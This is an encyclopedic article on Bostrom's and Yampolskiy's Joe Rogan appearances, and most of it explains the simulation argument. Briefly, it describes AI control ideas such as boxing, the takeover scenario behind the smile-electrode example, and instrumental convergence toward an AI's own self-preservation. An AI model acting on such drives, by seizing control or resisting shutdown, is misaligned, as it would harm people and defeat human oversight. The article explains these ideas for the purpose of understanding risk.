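# Nick Bostrom and Roman Yampolskiy on The Joe Rogan Experience, 2019 to 2026

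## The guests, the host and the three conversations

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a Latvian-born computer scientist, are academics known for warning about advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2026, Bostrom appeared twice and Yampolskiy once on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the podcast of the American comedian Joe Rogan. Bostrom's first conversation, in 2019, got stuck on his simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three propositions is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a computer simulation. Yampolskiy came on in July 2025 and argued that nobody will be able to control a machine far more intelligent than people. When Bostrom returned in July 2026, he and Rogan talked mostly about AI.

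Rogan has no training in philosophy or computer science, so both guests had to explain to him at length arguments they had first worked out for specialists.

### Nick Bostrom

Bostrom, who is 53, lists in his *Curriculum Vitae* a first degree from Gothenburg that covered philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI; further degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience; and a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics in 2000. He adds that as a graduate student he "dabbled in stand-up comedy on the London circuit"; Rogan is also a stand-up comedian.

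After lecturing at Yale for two years, Bostrom moved to Oxford. In 2005 he became founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the university that studied humanity's long-term prospects, and he ran it until it closed in April 2024. His Oxford professorship ended the same year, and he now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. His press page, *Media resources and contact information*, lists him as its Director of Research.

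Several of Bostrom's ideas that matter here date from when he was about thirty. He published a paper on existential risks in 2002 and the simulation argument in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. "Astronomical Waste", also from 2003, argues that every delay in developing technology forfeits an enormous number of potential lives across the galaxy, but that even a small reduction in the risk of losing that future altogether is worth more than a large gain in speed.

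Bostrom reached a much wider public with *Superintelligence* (2014), a *New York Times* bestseller about how machines might surpass human intelligence and why their makers might lose control of them. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking praised it, while the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni thought such machines too distant to worry about. In *Deep Utopia*, published ten years later and three weeks before his institute closed, Bostrom asked what people would do with their lives if the transition to such machines went well and they did every job better than humans could.

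In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promotes the use of technology to extend human capacities, and he once wrote an essay called "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up". He thinks every plausible route to a really good future probably involves superintelligence at some point, so the label "doomer", which people often apply to both him and Yampolskiy, doesn't fit him well.

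### Roman Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy came to AI from computer security. He received his doctorate from the University at Buffalo in 2008, with a thesis on intrusion detection and behavioural biometrics. Behavioural biometrics identifies computer users by how they act, such as their typing rhythm or style of play in a game, instead of by a password or fingerprint. The same methods can help distinguish people from programs, and Yampolskiy's early research included detecting bots, programs that pose as human players in online games. He joined the University of Louisville, in Kentucky, in 2008 and founded a cybersecurity laboratory at its engineering school.

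Yampolskiy often gets credit for coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. The phrase is so plain that it is hard to prove he used it first, but he was certainly early. At first he looked for ways to restrain a dangerous system. He advocated research into "boxing", which means confining an AI to an environment from which it cannot affect the outside world. In 2018 he and Michaël Trazzi proposed deliberately building weaknesses into AI systems, for example by barring a system from reading or changing its own source code.

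His more recent work is bleaker. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) he argues that lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible, and he opposes building one. He signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in the development of more capable AI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024 he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next hundred years at 99.9%. Bostrom shares Yampolskiy's worry, but he wants people to get superintelligence right rather than avoid building it.

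### Joe Rogan and his show

Rogan started in stand-up comedy in Boston in 1988, later acted and presented television programmes, and has long been a commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), the mixed martial arts promotion. He and a fellow comedian, Brian Redban, launched the podcast in December 2009. Its format has changed little. Rogan talks with a guest, usually for two to three hours, asking questions as they occur to him. There is no second guest to argue the other side. Jamie Vernon, the producer, looks up facts and video clips when Rogan wants them.

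This suits a guest with a long argument. A television interviewer would cut most philosophers off early, but Rogan has time to hear the argument and ask several questions about it. However, usually nobody in the room can catch an expert's mistake. Rogan himself said in 2021, after an outcry over his remarks on COVID-19 vaccines, that he was not a doctor and not "a respected source of information". When Donald Trump came on the show in October 2024, CNN counted 32 false claims and reported that Rogan had challenged none of them. A claim about the limits of computation is much harder for a layman to check than a presidential candidate's claims about familiar subjects.

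The show has the largest audience in American podcasting. Edison Research's *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q2 2026* (2026) ranks it first for the quarter that ended two weeks before Bostrom's return. Edison Research asked 5,006 people aged 13 and over who use podcasts every week which ones they had recently heard or watched, so the ranking measures how many people a show reaches, not how long they listen or watch. Apple (2025) also ranked the show first among the year's most popular podcasts in the United States.

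Absolute audience figures are less reliable. Rogan said in April 2019 that the show had 190 million downloads a month. His YouTube channel has about 21 million subscribers, and Podcast Rex's *How Big Is The Joe Rogan Experience?*, an undated newsletter, cites a Bloomberg count of 14.5 million Spotify followers. People may subscribe without hearing a given episode or download one without playing it, so none of these figures measures how many heard Bostrom or Yampolskiy. Edison's ranking is the best recent evidence of the show's reach, but it covers only the show as a whole.

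*The Joe Rogan Effect*, a working paper in economics by Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026), uses data from a research company that tracked what a panel of American internet users watched and listened to between January 2023 and October 2025. Rogan's show was by far the panel's most-consumed podcast. Men accounted for 83.4% of the time spent on it, and 88.5% of the time spent by people aged 28 or under. The median age of the audience was 35. The tracking period includes Yampolskiy's episode but neither of Bostrom's.

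It is harder to tell whether the show changes what its listeners do, but Ash and colleagues found a way to test this. Because Rogan is a UFC commentator, a UFC event in a city raises local Google searches for him and the time young men there spend on his podcast. The researchers compared how young men voted in primary elections after such events with how women and older people in the same places voted. In 2016 and 2020, when Rogan spoke well of Bernie Sanders, the events raised young men's turnout in Democratic primaries; in 2024, when he favoured Trump, they raised it in Republican ones. NASCAR races and boxing matches had no such effect, which makes it less likely that sport itself was responsible. This is decent evidence that Rogan can persuade listeners, but it concerns his own political opinions, which they heard over many episodes from a man they had come to trust. A guest who explains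 an unfamiliar idea once is in a weaker position to persuade them.

A single appearance can still matter. Andrew Yang, a presidential candidate who campaigned on the warning that automation would destroy jobs, averaged 62 donations a day in the month before his 2019 interview with Rogan and about 2,150 a day in the month after. But those donors had heard a politician ask for support, so the increase does not show that a philosopher would move anyone to act.

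### The vocabulary of AI risk

A **superintelligence** is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

**Alignment** means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Bostrom's standard example of how this could go wrong is an AI that engineers give the goal of making people smile. While the system is weak, it makes people smile by doing useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it takes over the world and puts electrodes into everyone's facial muscles, because that is more effective. This meets the goal the engineers wrote down but isn't what they meant.

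Bostrom makes two further claims that explain why he does not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have a stupid goal. His idea of instrumental convergence is that most sufficiently intelligent agents would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own continued existence, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, rejects the conclusion. He thinks that a superintelligent AI would have no desire to preserve itself and that experts can be trusted to make it safe.

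Yampolskiy more often speaks of **control**, meaning people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Either control or alignment can exist without the other. Engineers might keep a badly aligned system in check because they can still switch it off, and a well-aligned system might do no harm even if they could not switch it off.

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that people survive but can never overthrow would be an existential catastrophe, but a terrible war from which civilisation recovers would not.

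**p(doom)** is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, but there is no agreed method for calculating the figure. Estimates differ in the period they cover, which may be ten years or a hundred, in whether they count only extinction, and in whether they assume that superintelligence will arrive. Yampolskiy's 99.9% is for extinction within a century. Comparing it with somebody else's 10% tells us little unless we check these details.

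### The three episodes

| Episode | Guest | Date | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1350 | Nick Bostrom | September 2019 | The simulation argument |
| #2345 | Roman Yampolskiy | 3 July 2025 | Whether people can control a superintelligence |
| #2525 | Nick Bostrom | 14 July 2026 | Superintelligence, alignment, competition between developers, the future of work |

Spotify had exclusive rights to the podcast from December 2020 to February 2024. All three conversations fall outside that period, so none was confined to a single platform.

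In September 2019, when Bostrom's first episode came out, the dangers of AI were still a specialist's concern. OpenAI had announced its text generator GPT-2 that February but had not yet released the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's web page on the debate over his paper, lists the episode first among its recordings, above the replies from other philosophers.

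AI was a consumer product by the time of Yampolskiy's episode. OpenAI had reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025. TheTVDB's *#2345* (2025), an entry in a user-edited database, gives the running time as 134 minutes. Its description gets the title of his 2024 book slightly wrong, with "Unexplained" instead of "Unexplainable". The difference matters because his whole case depends on explanation being impossible, and "Unexplained" means only that nobody has managed it yet.

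Bostrom's second episode appeared a year later, less than three weeks before the EU's AI Act would allow the European Commission to fine makers of general-purpose AI models. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a written summary of the episode, Bostrom and Rogan discussed how soon superintelligence might arrive, how to align it, and whether to hurry for the sake of the problems it could solve or slow down for safety. They also discussed what would become of people whose work machines had taken over, a question Bostrom had raised in *Deep Utopia*.

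## The simulation argument as Bostrom published it

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level of development ever reaches technological maturity.
2. Almost no technologically mature civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations.

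A civilisation reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom calls the "posthuman" stage, when it has acquired most of the abilities that we can already show to be physically possible. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the people who lived before that stage, detailed enough that the simulated people are conscious. More than one of the propositions may be true.

### Minds on computers

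Bostrom's first premise is substrate-independence, the view in the philosophy of mind that a system is conscious because of the structure of its processing, whatever material does the processing. Silicon chips could therefore support a mind as well as brain cells do. Bostrom takes this as given in the paper without defending it, but he tries to assume as little as possible. His argument requires only that a computer would be conscious if it copied the processing of a human brain in fine enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He does not have to assume that any program that talks and behaves like a person has experiences. Anyone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious has reason to reject the argument at this premise, because a simulated history would then contain nobody who experiences anything.

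The second premise is that a mature civilisation would have enough computing power to run a huge number of ancestor-simulations. Bostrom relies on a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁴ operations per second, based on the processing in the retina, to 10¹⁷, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Assuming 100 billion people, 50 years of life each and 30 million seconds in a year, he calculates that simulating every human mind so far would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. His figures actually give about fifteen times that, but the error doesn't matter, because even at the corrected upper figure the planet-sized computer could run the whole simulation in fifteen millionths of a second.

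This covers only the brains. Bostrom thinks simulating the world around them would take little extra computing power, because the simulators need to include only enough of it to stop the inhabitants noticing anything odd. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and fill in what someone sees through a microscope only when they look. Computers inside the simulation are harder to fake, since people can check their results, so the simulation might have to represent them down to their individual logic elements. If somebody spotted an error, the simulators could edit that person's memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) compares this selective simulation to video games that draw only what a player can see, and he replies that critics who calculate the computing power needed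 to simulate an entire universe miss the point.

All the evidence about computing power comes from the world we observe, and if that world is a simulation, the laws of physics outside it may be different. Bostrom replies that this doesn't undermine his argument, because if we live in a simulation, the third proposition is already true, and if we don't, we can take the evidence at face value.

### Why at least one proposition must be true

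The core of the paper is a formula with four quantities:

- $f_P$ is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach technological maturity.
- $f_I$ is the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain individuals with both the interest and the resources.
- $N_I$ is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
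- $f_{sim}$ is the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations.

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P \times f_I \times N_I}{(f_P \times f_I \times N_I) + 1}$$

Each ancestor-simulation replays a civilisation's whole history up to maturity, so it contains as many people as the original did. The product $f_P \times f_I \times N_I$ is the average number of simulated histories for each real one. The 1 in the denominator stands for the real history.

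If 1% of civilisations reach maturity, 1% of those run ancestor-simulations, and each of these runs a million, there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulations for every unsimulated civilisation. The simulated share is then 100/101, or about 99%.

Counting people makes the result easier to believe. Suppose 10,000 civilisations each have 100 billion people before maturity, for a total of 10¹⁵ real people. A hundred of the civilisations mature, and one of those runs a million simulations of its own past. Each simulation contains 100 billion people, so this one civilisation produces 10¹⁷ simulated people, a hundred for every real person in all 10,000 civilisations.

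We can use the same numbers to see why we can't reject all three propositions. Let "almost no" mean less than 1% and "almost all" mean more than 99%. Anyone who rejects the first two propositions must put both $f_P$ and $f_I$ at 1% or higher. With a million simulations per interested civilisation, the product is at least 100 and the simulated share is at least 100/101, which is above 99%. So the third proposition is true. If $N_I$ is far larger than a million, as Bostrom expects, the argument also works with stricter thresholds.

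If $f_P$ is zero, the product is zero and $f_{sim}$ is 0/1, so nobody lives in an ancestor-simulation. But $f_P = 0$ also means that no civilisation ever matures, so the first proposition is true. If $f_I$ is zero instead, civilisations may mature but none of them runs simulations, so the second proposition is true. A low fraction is not enough to keep the simulated share small when each interested civilisation runs many simulations. If half of all civilisations mature and each interested one runs a million simulations, the simulated share stays below 1% only if fewer than about one mature civilisation in 50 million is interested.

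Bostrom finds it most natural to explain the first proposition by supposing that civilisations tend to develop some powerful technology that destroys them. His example is self-replicating microscopic robots that feed on organic matter. Extinction need not come soon, since a species could stay near our present level of technology for a very long time first. Civilisation might also collapse, leaving primitive societies that last indefinitely.

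The second proposition is true only if mature civilisations are remarkably alike. They might all come to think it wrong to create simulated people who suffer, though Bostrom points out that most of us don't regard the existence of the human race as a bad thing. Even if every civilisation objected, each would also have to stop any wealthy individual who disagreed from running simulations. Posthumans might instead lose interest, because they might learn nothing from such simulations and could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating their brains directly.

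Bostrom concludes from this argument that unless we are living in a simulation now, our descendants will almost certainly never run ancestor-simulations. People quote this conclusion much less often than the third proposition. It implies that someone who confidently expects humanity to have a long future and run many of these simulations can't also be confident of living in the original world.

### The indifference principle

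So far the argument concerns what share of people live in simulations. To say anything about you, Bostrom needs a rule that turns the share into a probability, and he calls it a "bland" indifference principle. If you know that a fraction $x$ of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, you should believe with probability $x$ that you live in one. In symbols:

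$$Cr(SIM \mid f_{sim} = x) = x$$

$Cr$ stands for credence, a person's degree of belief, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Bostrom supports the rule with a comparison from genetics. Suppose 30% of people carry a DNA sequence that has no effect they could notice. If you haven't had your DNA tested, you should think it 30% likely that you carry the sequence. Other people's thoughts and lives differ from yours, but none of those differences has any known connection with the sequence, so they give you no reason to change the figure. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to living in a simulation, as long as we know of no difference between the experiences of simulated and real people.

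He also asks what would happen if everyone bet on whether they are in a simulation. In the worked case, if they all bet that they are, 100 out of every 101 people win.

The principle covers only uncertainty about which person you are. It doesn't require you to give equal probability to any two theories you can't decide between, which is a much stronger rule that leads to well-known paradoxes. Bostrom also distinguishes it from the assumption behind the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity probably won't last very long. The doomsday argument requires us to reason as if we were a random sample from everyone who will ever live, even though we know we live in the early twenty-first century, whereas the bland principle applies only when we don't know which group we are in.

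Still, the simulation argument depends on this step as much as on the arithmetic. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) was willing to grant Bostrom everything up to this point but rejected the principle. Rogan could not accept it in 2019 either.

### The argument and the hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. The simulation argument does not establish this on its own. You also need some reason to reject the first two propositions, and Bostrom's paper doesn't give one. A pessimist who thinks nearly all civilisations destroy themselves can accept every step of the argument and still think we live in the original world.

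New evidence could make the simulation hypothesis more or less likely. If scientists discovered a danger on the way to maturity that almost no civilisation could survive, the first proposition would become more likely and the hypothesis less so. The hypothesis would become more likely if humanity came close to maturity with no such danger in sight. If we started running ancestor-simulations ourselves, Bostrom thinks this would be such strong evidence against the first two propositions that we would have to conclude that we live in a simulation.

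Bostrom's own credence in the hypothesis has never been very high. In the 2003 paper he suggests dividing belief "roughly evenly" among the three propositions, which would give the third a probability of about 33%. He recommends this division because we know so little about what mature civilisations are like, not because of the indifference principle. In the *New York Times* column *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy’s Couch*, Tierney (2007) reported Bostrom's gut feeling that the chance is 20%. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, attributes a similar figure to something Bostrom wrote in 2005. In 2009, replying to a philosopher who thought he was arguing that we live in a simulation, Bostrom wrote that he believed "we are probably not simulated". By 2025 he would say only that he gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability", partly because a number would suggest more precision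 than he has.

These statements are more consistent than they may seem. A one-in-five chance that we are in a simulation is substantial, but it also means that we are probably not in one. Readers understandably got a different impression, because Tierney told them in the same column that if they accepted one fairly reasonable assumption of Bostrom's, it was almost a mathematical certainty that they lived in somebody's simulation.

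People often tell Bostrom that they accept the argument and that it is obvious which proposition is true. They disagree about which one, and he thinks many of them, perhaps all, are overconfident.

### The 2011 patch

The formula leaves out how many people live in each civilisation, which matters. Bostrom's original version included the average population before maturity, but he used the same average for every civilisation, so it cancelled out. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, point out that this is a mistake. The civilisations that go on to run simulations might be the ones that mature quickly, and their histories would then contain unusually few people.

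Changing the earlier example shows the problem. As before, one of the 10,000 civilisations runs a million simulations and has 100 billion people before maturity. But suppose the others last much longer and average 100 trillion people each. There are still 10¹⁷ simulated people, but now there are about 10¹⁸ real ones, so the simulated share is about 9%. The formula still gives 99%. One civilisation in a hundred still matures, one in a hundred of those still runs simulations, and most people are real, so all three propositions are false by the thresholds used above.

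Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs and consider either one sufficient. The first adds the assumption that the average population before maturity is not astronomically larger in civilisations that don't run many simulations than in those that do. The argument still holds with a thousandfold difference, as in the example, if the interested civilisation runs a billion simulations instead of a million, because the simulated share then returns to 99%. They illustrate the repair with a difference of up to a millionfold. If simulating civilisations had about 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need an average of more than 10¹⁷ to exceed that limit. With 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years, and one would expect a species to have matured or died out by then.

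This is a reasonable assumption, but it makes the second proposition less striking. In an unpublished draft, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr (2017) reports a mistake in the proof that accompanies the first repair. According to Wehr, if populations can differ by a factor of a million and the thresholds are 1%, 1% and 99%, an interested civilisation has to run nearly a trillion simulations before the conclusion follows. On Bostrom's estimate of computing power, one planet-sized computer could do this in under six months. But the second proposition would then mean only that almost no mature civilisation runs a trillion ancestor-simulations, which could be true even if many of them run a billion.

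In the second repair, Bostrom and Kulczycki use what we know about our place in history to count only people in a position like ours. They rank people by how close in time they were born to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor, and suppose you are number one billion. However long a civilisation lasts, it can have only one person with that rank, so the trillions of extra people in the slower civilisations no longer count. In the example, the 10,000 real histories contain at most 10,000 such people and the million simulated histories contain a million. You are again at least a hundred times more likely to be in a simulation than not.

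This works only if we know nothing else about ourselves that suggests we are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of what such knowledge could be. Suppose we had reason to think that every civilisation that runs ancestor-simulations starts within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and shuts down any simulated civilisation that hasn't started running its own within a few years of building one. We have had such processors for decades without running any ancestor-simulations, so we would have evidence that we are not in a simulation. They say they know of no actual evidence of this kind.

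## 2019: Bostrom explains the simulation argument to Rogan

StrikeEngine's *Joe Rogan vs Nick Bostrom* (2019), a listener's account on a website about cars, places the start of Bostrom and Rogan's dispute about the simulation argument at 1:56:01 in episode #1350. The writer estimates that they repeated the same points for about ten minutes, but the account's timestamps suggest that it took longer. Bostrom had only just grasped Rogan's position at 2:12:53, nearly 17 minutes in, and he was still defending the argument at 2:27:18, close to the end of the interview.

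The writer mostly paraphrases and sides with Rogan, believing that Rogan asked a simple question and never got a direct answer. The account is therefore more reliable for the order of the exchange than for anyone's exact words.

### The dispute turn by turn

StrikeEngine summarises the three possibilities Bostrom set out: civilisations don't last long enough to create a simulation of the universe, they agree not to create one, or we are living in one. These resemble the propositions in Bostrom's paper but leave out the numbers. In the paper, an interested civilisation runs a huge number of simulations full of conscious people, and the argument depends on how many such people there are. If you picture one civilisation deciding once whether to build one simulation, it is hard to see why the third possibility should be true just because the other two are false.

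Rogan held that we are not in a simulation today, though we could live in one in the future. Bostrom answered that if our civilisation survives long enough to make simulations, and doesn't decide against making them, we are most likely in one now. This was a fair summary of the conclusion, but it didn't explain why the prospect of future simulations should make us think we are already in one, which was what Rogan was asking.

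At about 2:07 Rogan asked a more basic question about what made Bostrom think we are in a simulation now, and why he would even entertain the possibility. Bostrom said that he views the world in four dimensions, with time as one of them, and so looks at the whole of our civilisation's history at once. This view is useful for working out what share of all people are simulated, because the total has to include people who haven't been born yet. But it didn't give Rogan the reason he had asked for to believe that we are in a simulation. At least in StrikeEngine's account, Bostrom didn't go on to calculate the share.

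Bostrom next argued from duration, saying at 2:11:43 that over the complete lifetime of the universe, the period without simulations is tiny compared with the period with them. StrikeEngine's writer complains that he gave no reason to believe this. A worse problem is that the length of the period hardly matters. On the estimates in Bostrom's own paper, a planet-sized computer could replay every human mind in history a million times in about 15 seconds. If it did that once and nobody ever ran another simulation, the period with simulations would last about 15 seconds, yet simulated people would outnumber the people in the original history by a million to one. Arguing from duration also makes Rogan's view more attractive, because somebody has to live in the short period at the beginning, and Rogan thought that we do.

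By 2:12:53 Bostrom had understood that Rogan meant we live on an ordinary planet where nobody has made a simulation yet. He asked Rogan what follows if we never create one and what follows if we do.

This was Bostrom's most promising attempt, because either answer would have led back to the argument. If Rogan had said that we never create any simulations, Bostrom could have asked why not, and whether the same obstacle would stop nearly every other civilisation. If Rogan had said that we create a great many, most people who believe they are living in 2019 would be simulated, and he would have had to explain how he knew he was an exception. But Rogan was getting frustrated and brushed the question aside, which even the sympathetic writer considers a mistake.

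Near the end, at 2:27:18, Bostrom said there are probably many extraterrestrial civilisations, so ours is unlikely to create the first simulation in the universe. It would do so only if all the others had died out too early or chosen not to make any. This was a direct answer to Rogan's "not yet". Rogan could be fairly sure that no human being had made an ancestor-simulation, but he had no idea what had happened on other planets. The reply also assumes that the people in simulations made elsewhere have experiences like ours, because otherwise those simulations are not relevant. StrikeEngine's writer called the remark profound but thought Bostrom was assuming that only one simulation could run at a time, whereas the argument depends on there being a great many.

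### Where Rogan stopped

Getting from "someone will eventually run simulations" to "we are probably in one" takes two steps. The first is to count everyone with experiences like ours, across all of history, and find that most of them are simulated. The second, which Rogan did not take, is to apply that proportion to yourself, because you can't tell which group you belong to.

StrikeEngine's writer argues instead that Rogan was unknowingly defending the second proposition while Bostrom defended the third, so they were both right and had nothing to argue about. This can't be correct, because the second proposition is that mature civilisations almost never run ancestor-simulations at any time, and Rogan's point was that nobody has run one so far. Someone who thinks that simulations will be built later has good reason to reject the second proposition. Bostrom also didn't need to defend the third,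 since he only had to show that Rogan couldn't reject all three.

Rogan missed the inference, seemingly because he added a premise of his own, that we live before the first simulation. That is true if we are in the original history, but people in a simulated 2019 would also find that nobody had invented ancestor-simulations yet. Rogan was therefore assuming the point in dispute, and philosophers who have studied the argument disagree about whether he was entitled to do so.

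The word "simulation" may also have misled Rogan. Saying that we could live in one in the future makes it sound like a place that real people will enter, as a player enters a virtual world by putting on a headset. StrikeEngine's writer certainly thought of it this way, and explains Bostrom's view by saying that once virtual reality becomes indistinguishable from the real world, it is "inevitable" that we are living in a simulation. Rogan's reply makes sense if simulations work like that, because a person who has never put on the headset is not in the virtual world. But Bostrom's simulated people have no bodies outside the computer and never entered it from anywhere, so none of us would move into an ancestor-simulation when our descendants switched it on.

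At 2:07, Rogan was instead asking why anyone should believe that we live in a simulation, which is a good question. The simulation argument gives no reason to believe it unless you already have grounds for rejecting the other two propositions, and Bostrom could have said so. Ten years earlier he had written that we are probably not simulated, and if he had told Rogan that, they would have had less to disagree about. But according to StrikeEngine, he argued that we probably are in a simulation, although the writer adds in the same passage that this held only if the other two possibilities were false.

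The account includes no worked example with small numbers, though it is only a summary and the writer may have left out one that Bostrom gave. Such an example would have addressed the difficulty well. If a later civilisation ran ten simulations of the original 2019, eleven Joe Rogans would each tell a guest that nobody has made a simulation yet. All eleven would have the same evidence, and ten would be wrong. Rogan might still have objected that he knew which one he was, but he and Bostrom would at least have been arguing about the right step.

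### The second attempt, with Lex Fridman

Six months later, Bostrom explained the argument again to Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts long interviews. The conversation appeared in March 2020 as episode #83 of the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to the episode's published outline, they took up the simulation hypothesis at 2:48 and turned to the Rogan conversation at 1:01:43. Bostrom therefore had almost an hour to explain the background first, and he covered several points that had caused trouble in 2019.

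Bostrom began by saying that he means the simulation hypothesis literally. Under this hypothesis, some advanced civilisation has built a lot of computers, and our brains, along with everything we see and feel, exist because one of those computers is running certain programs. This differs from wearing a virtual-reality headset, because our brains are simulated too. He later contrasted the conscious people in an ancestor-simulation with the background characters in today's computer games, which have a body on the screen and a very simple mechanism for moving it.

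Bostrom also distinguished the simulation hypothesis from the simulation argument before he went through the three propositions. Fridman remarked that people would naturally take the two terms to mean the same thing.

Bostrom repeatedly stressed how much each of the first two propositions requires. StrikeEngine's writer had illustrated the first with a meteorite impact or a nuclear war. Bostrom told Fridman that a meteor might well destroy us in a few years, but that this would not make the proposition true, because almost all civilisations in the cosmos would have to fail too. The most likely cause of our own extinction may therefore be a poor explanation for why almost all civilisations fail. He made an exception if we are the only civilisation, because our extinction would then make the first proposition true by itself.

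Bostrom described the second proposition as a claim about convergence: out of a million mature civilisations, perhaps not one would choose to run simulations. Expense could not be the reason, because a mature civilisation wouldn't have to debate whether to spend half its GDP on a single simulation. If even a small part of it wanted to run them at any point in what might be millions of years, there would be millions of simulations. StrikeEngine's version of the three possibilities leaves out these large numbers.

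Fridman did get stuck briefly on Bostrom's claim that it makes no difference to the argument whether simulations are 100 years away or 50 million. He objected that a longer wait gives a civilisation many more opportunities to destroy itself. Bostrom agreed, and said that a longer wait would make the first proposition more likely and the others less so. But at least one of them would still be true.

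Bostrom cited Eric Drexler to show that the necessary computers are physically possible. Drexler is an engineer who in the 1980s studied what people could build if they could place individual atoms. He described a fairly crude computer of this kind, the size of a sugar cube, that would perform at a million times the level of a human brain. Bostrom also pointed out that our brains produce dreams every night, and that we often don't notice we are dreaming. A civilisation with planet-sized computers should find it much easier to create a convincing world.

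Fridman then admitted that, like many people, he jumped to the conclusion that we live in a simulation, because it felt unlikely to him that every civilisation destroys itself or that they all lose interest. He asked whether that was a mistake. Bostrom said "not necessarily", but added that we understand very little about what mature civilisations would want. He said they would probably create superintelligence before they could run many ancestor-simulations, and it might show them strong reasons for or against running them that we are too ignorant to notice.

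Superintelligence affects the first proposition less than it may seem to, because even if it killed us all, Bostrom said, it might reach technological maturity itself and could then run ancestor-simulations or decline to. When Fridman asked how likely each proposition was, Bostrom doubted that equal probabilities were the best supported, although he had suggested in his 2003 paper dividing belief roughly evenly among the three. He said he had generally avoided choosing between them.

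### How Bostrom reworded the step

Fridman thought Bostrom and Rogan had got "stuck a little bit", and he asked Bostrom on Rogan's behalf why somebody eventually creating a simulation means that we are in one now. The podcast released Bostrom's answer as a separate clip, *Nick Bostrom on the Joe Rogan Podcast Conversation About the Simulation* (2020).

Bostrom began by counting people. If the third proposition is true, he said, then in the world as a whole, "by the end of time as it were", there will be more simulated people with our kinds of experiences than unsimulated ones.

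He then said that there was "an extra step" between the claim about the world that most people are simulated and the claim that you are in a simulation right now. The second claim is indexical, which means that its truth depends on who makes it and when, like "I am in Oxford". Bostrom used his bland indifference principle to take this step. If there are ten times as many simulated people as unsimulated ones, and nothing in your experience shows which group you are in, you are ten times as likely to be simulated as not, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

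The view from the end of time is the four-dimensional view Bostrom had given Rogan at 2:07. In 2019, on StrikeEngine's account, he followed it by comparing a short period of time with a long one, and Rogan placed himself in the short one. In 2020 he followed it by comparing two groups of people. Rogan's kind of answer is much harder to give to the second comparison, because people can usually tell what year it seems to be, but members of both groups would name the same year. Bostrom also told Fridman that the count and the conclusion about oneself are separate steps. A listener who objects can then say which step is the problem.

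Fridman asked whether the principle was as intuitive as it sounded, and Bostrom said it seemed "pretty plausible" to him. Fridman did not object, but this is weak evidence that the new wording would have worked on Rogan. Fridman works in the field, had just spent an hour on the subject, and asked only about the inference, without disputing that we might be simulated.

Looking for flaws in the argument, Rogan wondered whether it needs infinite time. Bostrom said it needs only enough time for a universe to produce an intelligent civilisation that can run some ancestor-simulations. He added that civilisations could reach that point at very different times, since monkeys, or even bacteria, might take a billion years longer to appear on one planet than on another. So there need not be a single date when simulations begin across the universe, and Rogan's "not yet" could be true of the Earth even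 if simulations already exist elsewhere.

Fridman also suggested that the simulated share would eventually reach 100%. Bostrom thought it would stop short of that because no civilisation has unlimited resources. The universe is expanding, so a civilisation could reach only a finite amount of matter, even at the speed of light, and computing uses up energy that nobody can recover. Simulated civilisations might run simulations of their own, but the computer in what Fridman and Bostrom called "basement reality" would have to do the computing for every level. If each level requires a lot more computing power, there will not be very many levels, and most simulated people will live in those closest to basement reality.

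### What you know about yourself

Fridman asked how the simulation argument relates to the doomsday argument, which uses our place in the order of all human births to predict that humanity will end fairly soon. The comparison helps with Rogan's difficulty because it depends on what people already know about themselves.

Bostrom explained the doomsday argument with two urns, one containing 10 balls numbered from 1 to 10 and the other a million balls numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. You have one of the urns, and it is equally likely to be either. You draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of this is one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so you should be almost certain that you have the small urn.

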